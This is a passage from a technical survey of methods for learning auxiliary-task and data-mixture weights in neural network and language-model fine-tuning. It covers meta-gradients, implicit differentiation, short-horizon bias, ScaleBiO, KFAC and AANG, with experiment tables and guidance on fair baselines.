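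Dery and colleagues' derivation is missing a minus sign. Gradient descent on the formula as printed would lower the weights of helpful tasks, but their algorithm adds the cosine to the raw weight, which correctly raises the weights of helpful tasks.

The inverse Hessian makes low-curvature directions matter more than they do in an alignment score, because the same gradient moves the minimum further where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the validation gradient is $(1, 1)$ and an auxiliary gradient is $(2, -0.1)$. The alignment score is 1.9, so the task appears helpful. With the inverse Hessian, the score is $2/10 - 0.1/0.1 = -0.8$, so more weight on the task would eventually raise the validation loss.

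The formula also shows why the collapse comes from looking only one step ahead. If training has converged with all the weight on the end task, that task's own gradient and score are both zero, so an auxiliary task with a positive score would gain weight.

For a model with 125 million parameters, $H$ has about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries, so nobody inverts it directly. The usual substitute is the Neumann series,

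$$H^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^j$$

which converges if every curvature is positive and $\alpha$ is less than 2 divided by the largest one. Each additional term needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which software can compute without storing $H$. Keeping just the first term replaces $H^{-1}$ with $\alpha I$, a multiple of the identity matrix, and the derivative becomes

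$$-\alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)^\top \nabla L_i(\theta^*)$$

This is the alignment score computed at the end of training instead of at the current step. In the numerical example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the score has the wrong sign until the series has 23 terms, because the shallow direction's contribution accumulates slowly.

META-TARTAN's rule combines this identity approximation with two further shortcuts. It replaces the converged model with the current body and a newly trained head, and it takes each task's gradient at the current parameters. The separate head therefore corrects only part of the short-sightedness, because the body is still at its current parameters rather than its converged ones.

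### AuxiLearn

AuxiLearn, the method from *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, keeps more terms of the series. After several training steps, it updates the weights using a small separate set of end-task examples, computing the derivative as if training had converged. Training then continues from the same parameters. The end-task loss always keeps its full weight. A second network combines the task losses into an additional loss, either as a weighted sum or through a more flexible function that lets one task's influence depend on another task's loss.

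The main experiment used the same tasks as the earlier comparison of task and example weights. The end task was to identify 200 bird species, and the auxiliary tasks were to predict 312 visual attributes. The image network was pre-trained. Every picture had attribute labels, but only some had species labels. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 5 species labels each | 10 species labels each | All species labels |
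|---|---|---|---|
| End task only | 35.50 | 54.79 | 75.20 |
| Equal weights | 41.47 | 55.36 | 70.16 |
| Cosine rule, attributes combined | 42.57 | 55.65 | 71.30 |
| AuxiLearn, plain task weights | 41.71 | 54.77 | 70.97 |
| AuxiLearn, several linear layers | 45.84 | 57.08 | 73.60 |
| AuxiLearn, flexible function | 47.07 | 59.04 | 74.92 |

Plain task weights did about as well as equal weights, even with the better derivative. A stack of linear layers can also express only a weighted sum, yet it scored about 4 points higher with five labels per species. The paper attributes this to easier optimisation. The way the weights were represented mattered more here than implicit differentiation did. With all the species labels, every method that used the attributes did worse than training on the end task alone, although the flexible function came within 0.3 points.

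AuxiLearn used as few as 20 examples to learn how to combine the losses, and the flexible version performed similarly with 10 to 50. The methods differed less on labelling pixels in photographs of rooms, where the overlap score was 18.90% without auxiliary tasks, 19.94% with the cosine rule and 20.04% with AuxiLearn's plain weights. A version that used the losses of neighbouring pixels reached 20.54%.

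A second kind of collapse appeared in a regression experiment when the researchers tuned the weights on the training data instead of the separate validation set. The auxiliary weights fell to zero, which reduced the method to single-task learning. This result follows from the bilevel problem when a training loss replaces the validation loss, so a more accurate derivative cannot prevent it.

### Short-horizon bias

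Looking a few steps ahead instead of one may not help much. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied the problem for learning rates. Their model is a bowl-shaped loss whose gradients are noisy. The effect needs only two directions, one steep and one shallow:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 0.01\, y^2\right)$$

Suppose training starts at $(0, 10)$, where the loss is 0.5, and the gradient in $x$ has noise with a variance of 1. On average, a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $0.01\eta$ through progress in $y$ and raises it by $\eta^2/2$ through noise in $x$, so the best rate for one step is 0.01. Choosing the best one-step rate again at every step still leaves a loss of about 0.36 after 1,000 steps. A fixed rate of 0.5 raises the expected loss to 0.62 in the first step, but after 1,000 steps the loss is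 about 0.17. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the noise in $x$, and a short period at a lower rate would remove most of it.

Looking one step ahead can be optimal. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for bowl-shaped losses without noise, it is optimal to choose the best learning rate and momentum together at each step. (Momentum adds a share of the previous step to the current one.) For noisy gradients, they proved that choosing the best learning rate alone at each step is optimal if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Neural-network training usually meets neither condition. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, outlined in University of Toronto lecture slides, they tuned a learning-rate schedule to lower the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. Across their experiments, looking 100 steps ahead gave learning rates that were too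 small by orders of magnitude, and even looking 1,000 steps ahead sometimes made training extremely slow.

This problem affects task weights in two ways. First, if the weights need not sum to one, their total acts as a learning rate, and a derivative computed from the validation gradient after a noisy step tends to push that total down. The first-order alignment score avoids this because it ignores curvature. Second, even the first-order score undervalues shallow directions, where gradients are small, so a task that helps mainly along those directions scores low even if it helps a lot over a whole run. OL-AUX adds up one-step scores, which smooths the noise but doesn't correct this undervaluation.

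### Fewer weight updates over a longer horizon

*Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies theoretically how far ahead to look when updating weights. It considers data mixing, where the weights of several training domains sum to one and the mixture is evaluated by a validation loss. The algorithm takes $T$ training steps with fixed weights, differentiates the validation loss through all of them, and updates the weights with the same multiplicative rule as a softmax. A budget of $N$ training steps therefore allows $N/T$ weight updates.

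Their example of failure has a single parameter:

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{val}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

The first domain matches the validation data, so its weight $w$ should be 1. Training starts at $\theta = -R$ with $w = 0.5$. Both domains' gradients move the parameter towards zero, but the second domain's gradient is slightly larger because its minimum lies further away. With $R = 10$, the alignment scores are 100 and 110, so the wrong domain gains weight.

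For $T = 1$, Das and colleagues proved that the final weight of the correct domain is below one half if $R$ is large enough for the budget, and approaches 0 as $R$ grows. When the horizon is proportional to $\log R$, the first round moves the parameter past zero. After that, the second domain moves it in the wrong direction, and the correct domain gains weight at every update.

The failure is temporary if training lasts long enough. With $R = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the correct domain's weight stays below one half for at least 98 steps, after which it can recover. For the longer horizon, "converges to 1" overstates the proved result, which is that the final weight is at least about $e^{\alpha/2}/(1+e^{\alpha/2})$, where $\alpha$ is the step size for the weight update. This bound is 0.993 for $\alpha = 10$ but only 0.56 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Using gradient cosines would prevent the initial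 mistake, because both gradients point the same way until the parameter passes zero.

The general theorem assumes that each domain's loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The error in the learned mixture then has three parts. One grows as $\sqrt{T/N}$, because a longer horizon leaves fewer weight updates. Another comes from the short horizon and shrinks as $T$ increases. The third comes from approximating the Hessian and does not depend on $T$. Balancing the first two gives a best horizon that grows as

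- $\log N$ with exact gradients, and
- $\sqrt{N \log N}$ with gradients from random batches.

These are rates of growth, and the constants matter. Taken literally, the second rate gives a horizon of 83 steps for a run of 1,000 steps, or 12 weight updates. For exact gradients, the paper sets the horizon to $2\log N/(\eta\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. If $\eta\mu$ is 0.01, the horizon for the same run is 1,382 steps, which is longer than the run. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try horizons well above 1, but it doesn't give a way to calculate the right horizon.

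To avoid computing with the Hessian, Das and colleagues replace it with a constant, $\gamma$, times the identity. Each task then needs just a running sum of its gradients:

$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\gamma)\,u_i + \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The score is the inner product of $u_i$ with the validation gradient at the end of the round. In the experiment, $\eta\gamma$ was 0.0005, so the sum barely discounted any of its terms over a few hundred steps. The main difference from OL-AUX was that the validation gradient came from the end of the round.

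The experiment trained a small image network on three versions of a set of handwritten digits: unchanged, randomly rotated, and with wrong labels. The validation images were rotated, so the rotated version deserved the most weight. Over runs of 1,000 and 5,000 steps, short horizons gave the rotated digits too little weight and led to a high validation loss. Moderate horizons did best, and very long ones did worse because the loss weights changed too rarely. Each update adds up gradients over the whole round, so the loss weights could move about equally far in total at any horizon, which makes the comparison fairer than the one for OL-AUX. But the validation images came from the standard test set, and the paper reports no results on other data and no language-model experiments.

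### Carrying parameters over between weight updates

All these algorithms continue from the current parameters after each update to the loss weights, which is called a warm start. A cold start would retrain the model from its initial parameters each time. If the training loss is strongly convex and each training phase runs to convergence, the two give the same result, because the minimum does not depend on the starting point. An over-parameterised network has many minima, so its final state can depend on every set of loss weights it has trained with.

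Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, showed how much a model can retain in this way. They learned artificial training examples instead of task weights. In one experiment, the real data formed two concentric rings, and the method had to represent them with two artificial points. During warm-start training, the points traced the boundary between the rings, and the network learned all of it. A network retrained on only the points' final positions did poorly.

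The same thing happened with images. The table gives accuracy in percent on the real data. The first two rows are for a single artificial image, and the last two for a learned rule that modifies training images.

| Task | Cold start | Warm start | Retrained on the warm-start result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One artificial image, handwritten digits | 30.7 | 90.8 | 12.9 |
| One artificial image, CIFAR-10 | 17.6 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
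| Modified images, handwritten digits | 84.86 | 92.81 | 9.15 |
| Modified images, CIFAR-10 | 45.38 | 59.30 | 11.12 |

The problem should be milder for task weights, since ten weights applied to real data carry far less information than an image that changes at every step, but it still appears in AuxiLearn. AuxiLearn saved the best flexible loss function from the bird experiment with five labels per species, then retrained the image network with that function fixed. Accuracy averaged over ten random seeds fell from 46.7% to 40%, below the 41.47% achieved with equal weights.

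The final weights of a run may not work well if held fixed throughout another run. They may suit only a model that trained with different weights earlier, such as one that learned a general representation from auxiliary tasks and then trained mainly on the end task. Anyone reusing weights from one run in another should copy the whole schedule or test the final values as a new candidate.

Implicit differentiation has a related weakness in such networks. Where the training loss is flat in some directions, $H$ has no inverse. Vicol and colleagues point out that a Neumann series with $K$ terms then acts roughly like the inverse of $H + \frac{1}{\alpha K} I$, which limits the influence of low-curvature directions. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 20$, directions with curvature well below 0.5 have much less influence than the exact formula would give them. Differentiating through $K$ training steps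 has the same effect when the loss is quadratic, so a short series and a short horizon are biased in similar ways.

### Diagnosing and correcting short-sighted weights

An auxiliary weight may fall because its task really is useless. Collapse is the more likely explanation if all the auxiliary weights fall together while some of their alignment scores are still positive. A direct test is to save the model when the weights begin to fall and continue training from there twice, once with the learned weights and once with the weights held at their current values. If holding them gives a lower end-task loss several passes later, on data not used to set the weights, the learned weights are short-sighted.

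The remedies below start with those that need the least extra computation:

1. Check that the weight-setting examples are absent from the training data. Otherwise the auxiliary weights can vanish for the same reason as in AuxiLearn's regression experiment.
2. Compare gradients in the shared body only, and use cosines, so that neither the end task's head nor a long gradient decides the outcome.
3. Keep the end task's weight fixed and learn only the auxiliary weights. This stops the end task from crowding out the others, but its weight can no longer fall when its own labels are bad.
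4. Use a separately trained validation head. A language model that answers every task in text has no such head to replace.
5. Lengthen the horizon, for instance to 10, 30 and 100 steps, using a running gradient sum for each task. The memory for these sums grows with the number of tasks.
6. Try implicit differentiation with 5 to 20 terms of the series if the model trains close to convergence between weight updates. Early in a short fine-tuning run, the formula's main assumption does not hold.

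Lecture slides from the University of Toronto suggest testing whether a bilevel solution still works when training runs for much longer, when it restarts from scratch, and on data outside the training set. For task weights, the restart is the most informative test. Comparing a restart that uses the final task weights throughout with one that replays the recorded schedule separates the effect of the final weights from the effect of the order in which the weights were applied.

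## Applying the method to large language models

Even the one-step score is demanding for a model with billions of parameters. Ordinary multi-task training needs only one gradient per step, because the software can add up the weighted losses before differentiating. Alignment scores need a separate gradient for every task, plus one for the validation data.

### An estimate for 20 tasks

Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, has about 8 billion parameters, so one gradient takes about 16 GB at 2 bytes per number. Storing a gradient for each of 20 tasks, including the end task, would take about 320 GB. The H100, a high-end GPU of the same period, has 80 GB of memory.

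Many practitioners avoid training all the parameters and use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its rank-8 adapter has only 65,536. With these adapters on all the linear layers inside Llama-3-8B, the total is about 21 million parameters.

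| Storage | Full fine-tuning | Rank-8 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 16 GB | 42 MB |
| 20 task gradients and a validation gradient | 336 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Parameters and Adam's two running averages | 80 GB | 0.2 GB |
| The same, saved at each of 30 steps | 2,400 GB | 6.3 GB |

The last row shows the storage needed for the training path when differentiating exactly over a horizon of 30 steps. Adam's averages take 4 bytes per number here. Saving only some of the steps and rerunning those between them reduces storage but adds computation. Engstrom and colleagues (2025) use this approach in metagradient descent, which differentiates through whole training runs.

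To compute one-step scores, a program needs room for only three of the 21 gradients at a time, or 48 GB. It computes the validation gradient first, then goes through the tasks one by one, recording each task's score, adding its weighted gradient to a running total and discarding the task's gradient. This also works for normalised weights, because the program can divide the total at the end. A program that uses running gradient sums to lengthen the horizon must keep a separate sum for each task, which for 20 tasks takes 320 GB in full fine-tuning and 0.8 GB with adapters.

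The extra computation depends on how the tasks were batched before. If each of the 20 tasks already contributes a batch of the same size to every step, adding a validation batch of that size increases computation by 5%. If the tasks previously shared one batch and each now gets a batch of that size, a step takes 21 times as much computation. Scoring the tasks only at every tenth step would lower the average to 3 times the original computation per step.

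Adapters save much less computation than memory. The backward pass still has to go through the frozen model to reach the adapters in its early layers. It skips only the gradients of the frozen matrices, which account for roughly a third of the arithmetic in a training step.

If only the adapters are trained, the one-step derivation holds with $\theta$ standing for the adapter parameters, so the score needs only their gradients. If the whole model is trained, a score computed on the adapters is a substitute for the full-model score and may rank the tasks differently. In either case, the first scores depend only on the gradient for $B$, because LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero.

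### AANG: sampling tasks and sharing weights

Another way to save computation is to score fewer tasks at each step. Dery, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *AANG*, extended META-TARTAN to dozens of auxiliary tasks, which they generated by combining four choices:

- the text to use, such as the end task's own text or other papers in the field;
- how to alter the text, for instance by masking or replacing words;
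- which surrounding words the model may use for its prediction;
- what to predict, either the original words or the end task's label.

Tasks that share a choice also share part of their weight. Before normalisation, the weight of task $k$ is

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(u_k + c^{\text{text}} + c^{\text{change}} + c^{\text{context}} + c^{\text{output}}\right)$$

where $u_k$ belongs to this task alone and each $c$ belongs to every task that makes the same choice. At each step, AANG draws a random subset of the tasks, computes their meta-gradients and updates the terms in their weights. If a sampled task that reads from left to right helps the end task, its context term rises, and so do the weights of all the other left-to-right tasks. With 24 auxiliary tasks and a sample of four, a step needs six gradients (four auxiliary, one end-task and one validation) instead of 26.

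Ordinary fine-tuning datasets could share terms in their loss weights for language, subject or answer format. But sampling a bad dataset would then also lower the weight of a good one with the same features, and the good dataset's own term could correct this only when that dataset is sampled.

The experiments used RoBERTa and five small classification tasks. The table gives F1 scores for methods trained only on the end task's own text and labels.

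| End task | 24 tasks, fixed equal weights | Masked words only, learned weight | 24 tasks, AANG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 69.60 | 70.08 | 73.26 |
| Scientific relations | 83.37 | 81.48 | 82.98 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 83.42 | 84.49 | 83.91 |
| Partisan news | 97.95 | 96.84 | 98.46 |
| Stance of tweets | 71.02 | 72.70 | 72.46 |
| Average | 81.07 | 81.12 | 82.21 |

RoBERTa fine-tuned without auxiliary tasks averaged 77.97, so most of the improvement came from adding auxiliary tasks rather than from learning their weights. Learning the weights instead of fixing them added 1.1 points, and nearly two thirds of that came from the citation task. None of the differences between the best version with several auxiliary tasks and the best version with one was statistically significant.

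Adding text from other papers, ten times the amount in the end task, increased the number of tasks to 40 but raised the citation score only from 73.26 to 73.70. Dery and colleagues suggest that their approximate search works less well when there are more tasks to choose from. Larger samples helped on the citation and scientific-relation tasks, while smaller ones worked better on the chemical-protein and stance tasks.

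Early in training, AANG gave the largest weights to tasks that restore the original words. It later shifted weight toward tasks that predict the end task's label from altered text. It also lowered the weights of tasks that the model had begun to overfit.

### SAMA and ScaleBiO: avoiding second derivatives

SAMA (Choe et al., 2023) replaces the inverse Hessian in implicit differentiation with the identity matrix, which takes little computation but ignores curvature. For plain task weights, the result is again an alignment score. The largest model in its experiments was BERT, a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters.

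ScaleBiO, the method of Pan and colleagues, keeps some information about curvature without computing a second derivative. It uses two copies of the model, with parameters $\theta$ and $u$, and solves

$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\; \max_{u}\;\; L_{\text{val}}(\theta) + \alpha\left[L_{\text{total}}(\theta, w) - L_{\text{total}}(u, w)\right]$$

The bracket measures how far $\theta$ is from minimising the weighted training loss. It replaces the requirement that the inner training has converged, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty for violating it. Each iteration has three parts:

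1. Take a training step on $u$, using only the weighted training loss.
2. Take a training step on $\theta$, using the validation loss plus $\alpha$ times the weighted training loss.
3. Compare each source's loss under the two copies, and change its weight against the derivative $\alpha\left[L_i(\theta) - L_i(u)\right]$.

The copies differ only in that $\theta$ is also trained on the validation data. If this extra training lowers the loss on source $i$, the source is consistent with the validation data and its weight increases.

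How this rule relates to the earlier ones depends on how long the two copies train. If both start from the same parameters and take one plain gradient step with the same learning rate and training batch, they differ by $-\eta \nabla L_{\text{val}}$, and the derivative is proportional to the negative of the alignment score. If both converge instead, they differ by about $-\frac{1}{\alpha} H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{val}}$, which gives the formula from implicit differentiation. Training the copies for longer therefore lets ScaleBiO account for more of the weights' long-term effect on validation loss.

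The one-parameter example from the horizon theory shows the converged case. The losses are $L_1 = \frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, $L_2 = \frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, and both weights are one half. The copy trained only on the sources ends at $u = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 10$, the other copy ends at $\theta = 0.455$, and the approximate derivatives are −0.217 for the first source and +0.238 for the second, so the first source correctly gains weight. The exact derivatives are −0.25 and +0.25. With $\alpha = 100$, the approximation improves to −0.246 and +0.249.

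A larger $\alpha$ makes the estimate more accurate but more sensitive to noise, because $\alpha$ multiplies the difference between two nearly equal losses. At $\alpha = 100$, the first source's losses under the two copies are 0.1225 and 0.1250. ScaleBiO computes both losses on the same training batch, so much of the sampling noise cancels.

The method suits large models because it scores sources by their losses, so each iteration needs three gradients (one for $u$ and two for $\theta$), however many sources there are. Memory use is harder to reduce. Two copies of a model with 32 billion parameters, their gradients and Adam's averages would take about 770 GB, more than the 640 GB of eight H100 GPUs. Pan and colleagues therefore update only one randomly chosen block of parameters in each copy at a time, so the gradients and averages need much less memory.

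The convergence proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is not true for neural networks. Under this assumption, the squared gradient of the validation loss with respect to the loss weights shrinks as $N^{-2/7}$ over $N$ iterations, so halving the bound takes about 11 times as many iterations. The proof guarantees only that this gradient becomes small, so it is too strong to call the weights "optimal".

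### Approximating curvature layer by layer

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) puts curvature back into implicit differentiation using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC). KFAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a 768 by 768 layer, the exact curvature matrix has about 350 billion entries, while the two small matrices have 1.2 million in total.

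If $V$ is the part of the validation gradient that belongs to a layer, $A$ is now the input matrix and $B$ the output matrix, the product with the inverse Hessian becomes

$$B^{-1} V A^{-1}$$

This takes two small inversions instead of a long Neumann series. The price is that KFAC ignores interactions between layers.

In a linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples, the relative error in the inverse was 0.008 for KFAC, 0.24 for a 20-term Neumann series and 0.49 for the identity matrix. This comparison favors KFAC, which is exact for linear regression apart from sampling noise, so the method's results on language models are more informative.

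### Experiments that tune a mixture

Liao and colleagues used RoBERTa to compare SAMA and KFAC on end tasks also used in AANG. A small network weighted individual examples of the auxiliary text, while the end task's loss kept its full weight. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs.

| End task | Plain fine-tuning | Auxiliary text, uniform weights | SAMA | KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and proteins | 82.54 | 83.97 | 83.75 | 85.04 |
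| Partisan news | 90.05 | 94.64 | 95.18 | 95.13 |
| Citations | 67.85 | 72.86 | 71.75 | 72.98 |
| Scientific relations | 79.87 | 80.49 | 81.06 | 81.22 |
| Average | 80.08 | 82.99 | 82.94 | 83.59 |

Joint training with uniform weights added 2.9 points on average. SAMA's learned weights added nothing further, and KFAC's added another 0.6. KFAC's gain of 1.1 points over uniform weights on chemicals and proteins is well above the standard deviations of about 0.25, but its difference of 0.1 on citations is far too small to be meaningful.

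Two of ScaleBiO's experiments are much larger. For mathematics, Pan and colleagues learned weights for ten sources totaling 2.4 million examples, drew 20,000 examples according to the weights, and fine-tuned the model on them. This tests whether the final weights work when fixed throughout a new run. They compared this with LESS, which selects examples by their estimated influence, and RHO-LOSS, which selects them by comparing the losses of two models. The figures are percent accuracies on GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems).

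| Model | Test | Uniform | Better of LESS and RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 53.6 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | MATH | 14.2 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 65.0 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | MATH | 36.7 | 38.9 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 56.3 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 24.8 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | GSM8K | 78.1 | out of memory | 87.1 |
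| Qwen-2.5-32B | MATH | 54.0 | out of memory | 59.8 |

ScaleBiO had the best score in every row, but the scores are reported without any measure of spread between runs. All ten sources were chosen because they help with mathematics, so the experiment tests whether ScaleBiO can find good proportions rather than whether it can detect harmful data.

The other experiment used a more realistic collection of 18 sources with 4.2 million examples, some barely related to the test, such as conversations in other languages. The models trained on 10,000 selected examples, and GPT-4o graded their answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10. With the three smaller models, ScaleBiO scored between 7.12 and 7.76, compared with 5.31 to 6.66 for uniform weights and 6.89 to 7.38 for RHO-LOSS.

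The learned weights differed a lot between model families but much less within a family. Weights learned on Llama-3-8B raised the score of Llama-3-70B from 7.85 to 8.05, so it may be possible to learn weights on a small model and use them on a larger one from the same family. That would save most of the resources needed to compute meta-gradients on a large model, but the evidence is only one comparison.

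Pan and colleagues also tried to recover known proportions with GPT-2. They trained on 40,000 Chinese and 40,000 English instructions and validated on 600 Chinese and 400 English ones. The learned weights came close to 60:40, which they describe as the optimum, although the best weight for a language that is harder to learn may be higher than its share of the validation data.

*Select-then-differentiate* reports that its branch-selecting method, HG-MS, had the best mathematics scores on the four models in the table above. These results come from the paper's own comparisons, which used LoRA and the same fine-tuning budget for every method. The theory behind HG-MS has little bearing on models of this size. The method's squared selection error shrinks with the number of samples $N$ as $N^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the number of directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training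 loss. With $k = 10$, halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as many samples, and a large network has far more than ten such directions.

### Experiments with bad data

ScaleBiO's most direct test of harmful data replaced the answers in one source with full stops, an error that is easy to detect. A subtler test combined 1,000 answers written by GPT-4 with 9,000 written by a weaker model, all to the same kind of instructions. With GPT-4's answers as validation data, the source weights learned with GPT-2 favoured the GPT-4 source, even though it made up only a tenth of the training data.

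*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* weighted two groups of answers for Llama-3.2-1B: those that people had preferred and those that they had rejected. Its method, LeGo-BiO, treats fine-tuning as a black box:

1. Fine-tune the model with the current weights and record the resulting parameters.
2. Change one weight slightly, fine-tune again and record the change in the parameters.
3. Divide this change by the change in the weight, then take the inner product with the validation gradient.

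The result estimates how the weight affects the validation loss without access to the training loss or its gradients. Updating all the weights once takes one fine-tuning run per group plus one more, which is three runs here but would be 21 with 20 tasks. Rank-8 adapters keep the number of recorded parameters small. LeGo-BiO reached about the same loss as three methods that use the training loss directly. But a low loss on preferred answers does not show that the model's own answers improved, and a rejected answer is often only worse than the alternative, not wrong.

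Synthetic data is a more practical problem, because a language model can produce good and bad examples in the same batch. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* compares one weight per source with one weight per conversation. Its method, BOOST, uses the same penalty as ScaleBiO, but a small network takes each conversation as input and outputs its weight. BOOST also resets the copy $\theta$ to $u$ in every round and updates the conversation weights much more slowly than it updates the model.

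The table shows average rewards when little real data was available. In the shopping task, Llama-3-8B had to find and buy a product that matched a description. In the guessing game, GPT-2 had to identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. "Returns" and "Q-learning" are two ways of training on recorded conversations.

| Task and training method | Real data only | Synthetic data added, no weights | ScaleBiO, two source weights | BOOST |
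|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, returns | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Shopping, Q-learning | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Guessing, returns | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| Guessing, Q-learning | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

In all four rows, using one weight per source, two in total, achieved more than half of BOOST's improvement over unweighted synthetic data. Weighting individual conversations helped further because quality varied within each source. BOOST gave some synthetic conversations a high weight and some real ones a low weight. It tended to favour synthetic conversations that resembled the real ones. The correlation between a synthetic conversation's weight and its distance from the real ones was weak in the shopping task (−0.10) and stronger in a third task, negotiating car prices (−0.49).

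Liao and colleagues ran the harshest test of label noise. They fine-tuned BERT on three text-classification datasets with unreliable automatic labels and learned a weight for every training example. They also varied how many of BERT's 12 layers they trained. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Layers trained | Plain training | SAMA | KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
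| TREC | 1 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 77.6 |
| TREC | 12 | 60.6 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| SemEval | 1 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| SemEval | 12 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| YouTube | 1 | 68.5 | 77.9 | 81.3 |
| YouTube | 12 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 76.1 |

With all layers trained, SAMA did worse than plain training on two of the three datasets, while KFAC did better than plain training on all three. KFAC took 10 to 11 times as long as plain training, and SAMA 5 to 6 times. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative way to account for curvature, took more than twice as long as KFAC and were less accurate on every dataset.

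Both weighting methods worked better with one trained layer than with twelve, while plain training did about equally well in either case. If the improvement came from memorising fewer wrong labels, plain training would probably have improved too, so it more likely came from better weights. Liao and colleagues suggest that meta-gradients are more stable with fewer parameters. If so, computing scores on adapters could improve the weights as well as save memory, but this experiment did not include adapters, which spread their parameters over all the layers.

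## Testing learned weights against simpler choices

Many reported gains from learned weights are only a point or two over uniform weights, and META-TARTAN roughly tied with uniform weights. Uneven tuning can produce a difference of that size. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, simulated tuning the learning rate on a coarse grid of three values, each ten times the previous one, and shifted the grid to nine different positions. Across those positions, the best result from each grid had a standard deviation six to seven times that of repeated runs with different random seeds. If two methods are tuned on different coarse grids, one can therefore score higher over many seeds even when it is no better than the other.

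### What a fair test needs

Every method should get the same total compute, including compute for tuning. Suppose a run with learned weights takes twice as long as a run with fixed weights. Trying three step sizes for the weight updates at four learning rates takes 12 runs. The same compute is enough for 24 runs with fixed weights, which could cover six weights at four learning rates. Extra compute can also be used to train a larger model. When Xin and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each task, training slowed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. An ordinary model with four times as many layers ran at about the same speed, and scaling up the model this way consistently improved results on both tasks.

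The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gain to be detected. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.8 points. Detecting a true gain of 1 point 80% of the time takes about 16 runs per method at the usual 5% significance level. Giving every method the same seeds, and so the same data order and initial heads, can reduce the number of runs needed.

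Settings chosen on the model-selection data should be rerun with new seeds before the final test. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, Xin and colleagues measured the error of fixed weights at 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data. That gap is larger than the differences in test error between the methods they compared. Published error rates for fixed weights on CelebA ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%, so copying a baseline from another paper is unreliable.

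Five baselines separate the possible sources of a gain:

1. Training on the end task alone, with its own learning rate and stopping point, shows whether the auxiliary data help at all.
2. Uniform weighting separates the value of the data from the value of the weights.
3. A tuned fixed weight shows whether the weights need to change during training. With many auxiliary tasks, one shared weight is a practical version, and in the bird experiment it beat separately learned weights when few labels were available.
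4. Leaving out each suspect task in turn shows which ones do harm. Two datasets that teach the same thing can each look dispensable, so it is worth leaving out both together as well.
5. Replaying the learned final weights as constants in a new run shows whether the method has found good proportions or whether its schedule matters.

If the replay with the final weights performs as well as the original run, later runs can copy those weights and skip the meta-gradient. If it performs worse, the run's average weights are worth replaying too, because the final weights may suit only the end of training.

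Two other useful controls are easy to run. One is random weighting, which achieved much of the gain that learned example weights did under uniform noise. The other is to add a copy of an auxiliary dataset with its answers shuffled. A method that increases the weight of this copy during training, as OL-AUX did with random labels, is unlikely to protect the model from a real labelling error.

### The theoretical case for a fixed weight

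The linear model of Milanesio and colleagues gives a reason to expect a fixed weight to work well. With the end task's weight at 1, the best auxiliary weight in that model is about 0.41, whatever the correlation $\rho$ between the tasks. The table shows the change in error relative to training without the auxiliary task.

| Auxiliary weight $\beta$ | Identical tasks ($\rho = 1$) | Related tasks ($\rho = 0.5$) |
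|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8% | −2% |
| 0.25 | −15% | −4% |
| 0.41 | −17% | −4% |
| 0.6 | −15% | −4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +67% | +17% |

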